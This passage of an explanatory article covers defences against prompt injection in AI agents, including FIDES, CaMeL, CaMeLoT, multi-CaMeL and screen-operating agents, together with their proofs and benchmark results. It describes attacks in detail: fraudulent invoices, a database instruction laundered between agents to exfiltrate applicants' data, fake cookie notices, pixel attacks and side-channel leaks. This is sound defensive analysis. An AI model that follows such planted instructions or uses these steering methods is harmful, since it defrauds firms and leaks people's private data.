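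FIDES labels each value as trusted or untrusted and can also record who may read it. When a new value depends on *x* and *y*, it is untrusted if either of them is, and its permitted readers are

readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If Ann, Bob and Cem may read one document and Bob, Cem and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cem may read a summary of both. Costa and colleagues use two basic rules. The agent may take an action with consequences only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. It may send a message only if every recipient is permitted to read the contents. A developer can relax the first rule for particular arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

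The planning model's history also has a label. In an ordinary agent, the first email makes the whole history untrusted, so the trust rule blocks every later action with consequences. FIDES keeps the history trusted by moving only the untrusted fields into variables.

Some tasks require the planning model to learn something about the hidden text. Suppose a user asks the agent to look through three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model can have the quarantined model answer only yes or no. The answer is untrusted, but a policy can accept it because a single bit is too little to carry an instruction. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into a variable. An attacker can still put a false meeting in the calendar, but can't make the agent do anything else.

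On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its rules, and none against FIDES with its rules. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because they used only one fixed attack. They also labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's injections appeared in it, whereas a developer has to choose the labels without knowing where the attacks will be. Finally, they excluded cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks but that only changed some text or sent a message the rules allowed.

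### The account number on the invoice

The false invoice is a hard case for both systems. The firm's agent needs an account number, and the only one in the plan above comes from a stranger's email. A strict policy blocks the payment because the number is untrusted, but it also blocks every genuine bill for the same reason. A loose policy that accepts account numbers from emails lets the fraud through. The labels don't distinguish genuine invoices from false ones, because both come from outside the firm.

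An independent record of the payee resolves this, such as the tool wrapper's list of approved accounts. The clerk named the printer in the request, so the name is trusted, and the plan can use it to look up the account number:

```
account = approved_account("printer")
pay(account=account, amount=bill.amount)
```

Now only the amount comes from the email. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a strict rule that forbids a transfer if either the recipient or the amount is untrusted. That rule would still block this payment, so the firm needs one that requires a trusted account but accepts an amount from an invoice up to a cap. With the cap of 5,000 euros from the previous section, an attacker could at worst make the firm overpay the printer by 200 euros.

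FIDES is designed to protect the firm even if the agent can edit the list, because it also labels whatever a tool writes. A record that contains a number from a stranger's email becomes untrusted, and the trust rule blocks a later payment that uses it.

A broader request, such as paying all the bills that arrived this week, is harder to secure because the suppliers' names come from the emails too. The firm could have the quarantined model choose from a list of, for example, ten approved suppliers, just as FIDES restricts an answer to yes or no. An attacker could then cause a payment to the wrong approved supplier but not to himself. Costa and colleagues describe such restricted answers but did not include them in their AgentDojo tests.

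### What the proofs cover

CaMeL protects control flow by having the planning model finish the program before any tool runs, so untrusted text can't add a line to it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity and defines it as execution that stays within a plan determined only by the user's request and other trusted information. The property holds even if the quarantined model follows every injected instruction. However, untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs.

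The argument depends on the user's request being trustworthy, which it may not be if the user pastes in text from an attacker's website. Checks on the data also require an interpreter that labels everything correctly, and CaMeL's interpreter doesn't always do this. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a flaw that Garby, Gordon and Sands identified. Suppose a plan sets a value to "not urgent" and changes it to "urgent" if an email says so. If the email doesn't, the value stays "not urgent" and keeps its trusted label, even though the email determined it.

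Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that no step the agent takes may copy a secret to a place where an attacker can see it. More precisely, if two sets of stored data look the same to the attacker, they must still look the same to the attacker after the same steps are applied to each. The proof assumes that the labels are right and that the model always gives the same output for the same input, whereas deployed models usually choose their words partly at random.

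Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an attacker can infer from which steps the agent took. If an agent emails a supplier only when the firm's balance is above 10,000 euros, sending the email reveals that the balance is above that amount, whatever the email says. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a more serious example, in which a loop fetches a web page as many times as the value of a secret number, so anyone with the site's logs can learn the number. Noninterference, the stricter definition that Dongol also set aside, would rule out such leaks. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid tools with publicly visible effects once the agent might have read private data.

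None of these proofs shows that a payment goes to the right account. Whether it does depends on the firm's rules and on who can write to its records.

### What the separation costs

Costa and colleagues measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when nobody attacked them. "Rules" in the table means FIDES's policies.

| Suite | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
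|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES completed more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules, except in the travel suite, but far fewer than an agent with no protection. In the banking suite, its completion rate had already dropped to 65% before Costa and colleagues turned the rules on, partly because GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. The rules lowered it to 53%. Most of the blocked banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules are meant to prevent. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are old now, so the loss in completed tasks is probably smaller with current ones.

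These are the developers' own figures. Nikolaou and colleagues independently tested CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. In the banking suite it completed 6 of 16 and blocked at least 6 more. Many of the failures in other suites had nothing to do with security, because the model wrote a plan that didn't do the job. Nikolaou and colleagues didn't report how many tasks the same model completes without CaMeL, so we can't tell from this test how much CaMeL reduces task completion. Tallam and Miller attribute a completion rate of 67% to CaMeL's developers, but they cite an unrelated paper.

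Peters-Gill and colleagues did include an unprotected baseline, in a test where several agents share industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They ran CaMeL without any data policies, so this is the cost of planning blind, before any rule blocks a payment. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected in a document can add a step, whereas CaMeL can take only the steps its plan anticipated. (One of the paper's authors also worked on CaMeL.)

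There is less evidence on time. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, report that their version of CaMeL processed 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Their version of FIDES processed 29.6 times as many because it consulted the planning model again at every step with the full history. Token counts affect price and speed but don't measure waiting time directly. Tallam and Miller estimate that a task with ten emails could take more than ten seconds, at one to two seconds per model call. Running the calls in parallel would shorten the wait. We know of no independent measurement of the delay.

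Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to write the policies either, but Nikolaou and colleagues' comparison lists 28 security policies in CaMeL for AgentDojo's four simulated environments, plus rules for labelling the output of 46 functions. Tallam and Miller worry that separate policies may duplicate or contradict one another in companies with hundreds of connected services. Developers also have to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code for results it never sees.

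### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call just before making it, so a plan may fail at its last step after many model calls and some real actions. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program first:

1. The planning model writes its program as usual.
2. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of all the points it can reach and the possible moves between them.
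3. It marks which tool the program calls at each point and whether the arguments could be untrusted.
4. A model checker, a program that searches every path through the map, tests each path against the rules.
5. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and rewrites its program.

Developers write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens in what order. The strict rule about transfers, for example, is

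AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" means the value may come from an untrusted source. CaMeLoT would reject the original plan for the printer's bill before the agent fetched the email.

Temporal logic can also express requirements that CaMeL's policies can't easily capture, because each policy looks at a single call. For example, a firm could require a phone check before any change to a supplier's account. Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules of this general kind on an agent for a computer security team. The agent had to get human approval before disconnecting a machine and close every case it opened. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison shows what temporal logic adds, not how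 often such plans occur.

The check is exact only for the simplified map. CaMeLoT can't determine in advance who will have access to a file when the program runs, so it leaves such checks to CaMeL. It treats doubtful values as untrusted and assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It can fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. In the AgentDojo test, it let through 51 successful plans, compared with CaMeL's 49, mostly because it skips the checks that depend on run-time information.

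### Agents that instruct other agents

Firms increasingly divide work among several agents, one of which receives the request and delegates parts of it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a system isn't safe even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent reads the database, a coordinating agent has the result summarised, and a third agent sends messages. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database.

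The database agent and the coordinating agent both treat the planted text as data, and their plans don't change. But the coordinating agent then inserts the summary into an instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model trusts its instructions as if they came from a user, so it reads the planted text and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. Anthropic's classifier checks delegated instructions in Claude Code for a similar reason.

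They also prove a general result about any system of two or more agents arranged in a hierarchy, with at least one tool that returns untrusted data. They assume that some request will make an agent use a tool and pass its output to another agent as part of an instruction. Under that assumption, there is always at least one request for which untrusted text can change the system's plan, even if every agent protects its own control flow. The proof doesn't establish how common such requests are.

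Multi-CaMeL fixes this by giving each agent two separate inputs, one for instructions and one for variables. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so such data must be passed as a variable, along with its labels. This restores control-flow integrity for the whole hierarchy if the interpreter tracks every dependency. The current software doesn't fully do so, because multi-CaMeL inherits the labelling flaw described above.

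In tests on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Without protection, 36% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, so the test can't measure how much CaMeL adds for GPT-5.5. The attacks were not adaptive, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as general resistance. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

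### Agents that operate a screen

This approach seems poorly suited to an agent that uses a computer through its screen, because the agent normally looks at the screen after every click to decide what to do next, and the screen may show an attacker's text. Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write its whole program without seeing the screen. The program contains a branch for each situation the model expects, such as a browser that is already open or a cookie notice. A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports what is on it, another call returns true or false depending on whether the report matches the expected situation, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

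These plans are much longer than those for ordinary tools, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. About half of each plan never ran. Foerster and colleagues tested the plans on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and say the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. This figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, and counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the agent completed 31 of the 109 tasks, or 28%. A user can't take the best of five attempts at a task like paying a bill, because a failed attempt may already have sent money.

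The planted text can't add an action to the plan, but it can affect which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Many plans include a step that closes cookie notices. In one test, an advertisement imitated such a notice, the quarantined model reported it as real, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. In another test, small changes to an advertisement's pixels misled the quarantined model about where to click.

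Foerster and colleagues tried two defences, comparing the picture with the page's underlying code and asking a different model to confirm the target. The pixel attack got past both. The false cookie notice got past the comparison in some types of advertisement, and the second model couldn't reliably tell false notices from real ones without also flagging harmless pages. Like the guards in earlier sections, these defences only lower the odds that an attack succeeds.

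CaMeL's data policies are hard to apply here because a tool call that pays someone has a field for the account number, whereas a click has only a position on the screen. Two coordinates don't show whether the click will close a notice or confirm a transfer. If the firm's agent pays bills through the bank's ordinary website, the payee therefore has to be checked elsewhere, for example against the bank's own list of approved recipients. Foerster and colleagues did not test a fraudulent transfer, but they expect one to be harder to cause than a stray click, since the attacker would have to mislead the quarantined model several times in ways that fit the plan.
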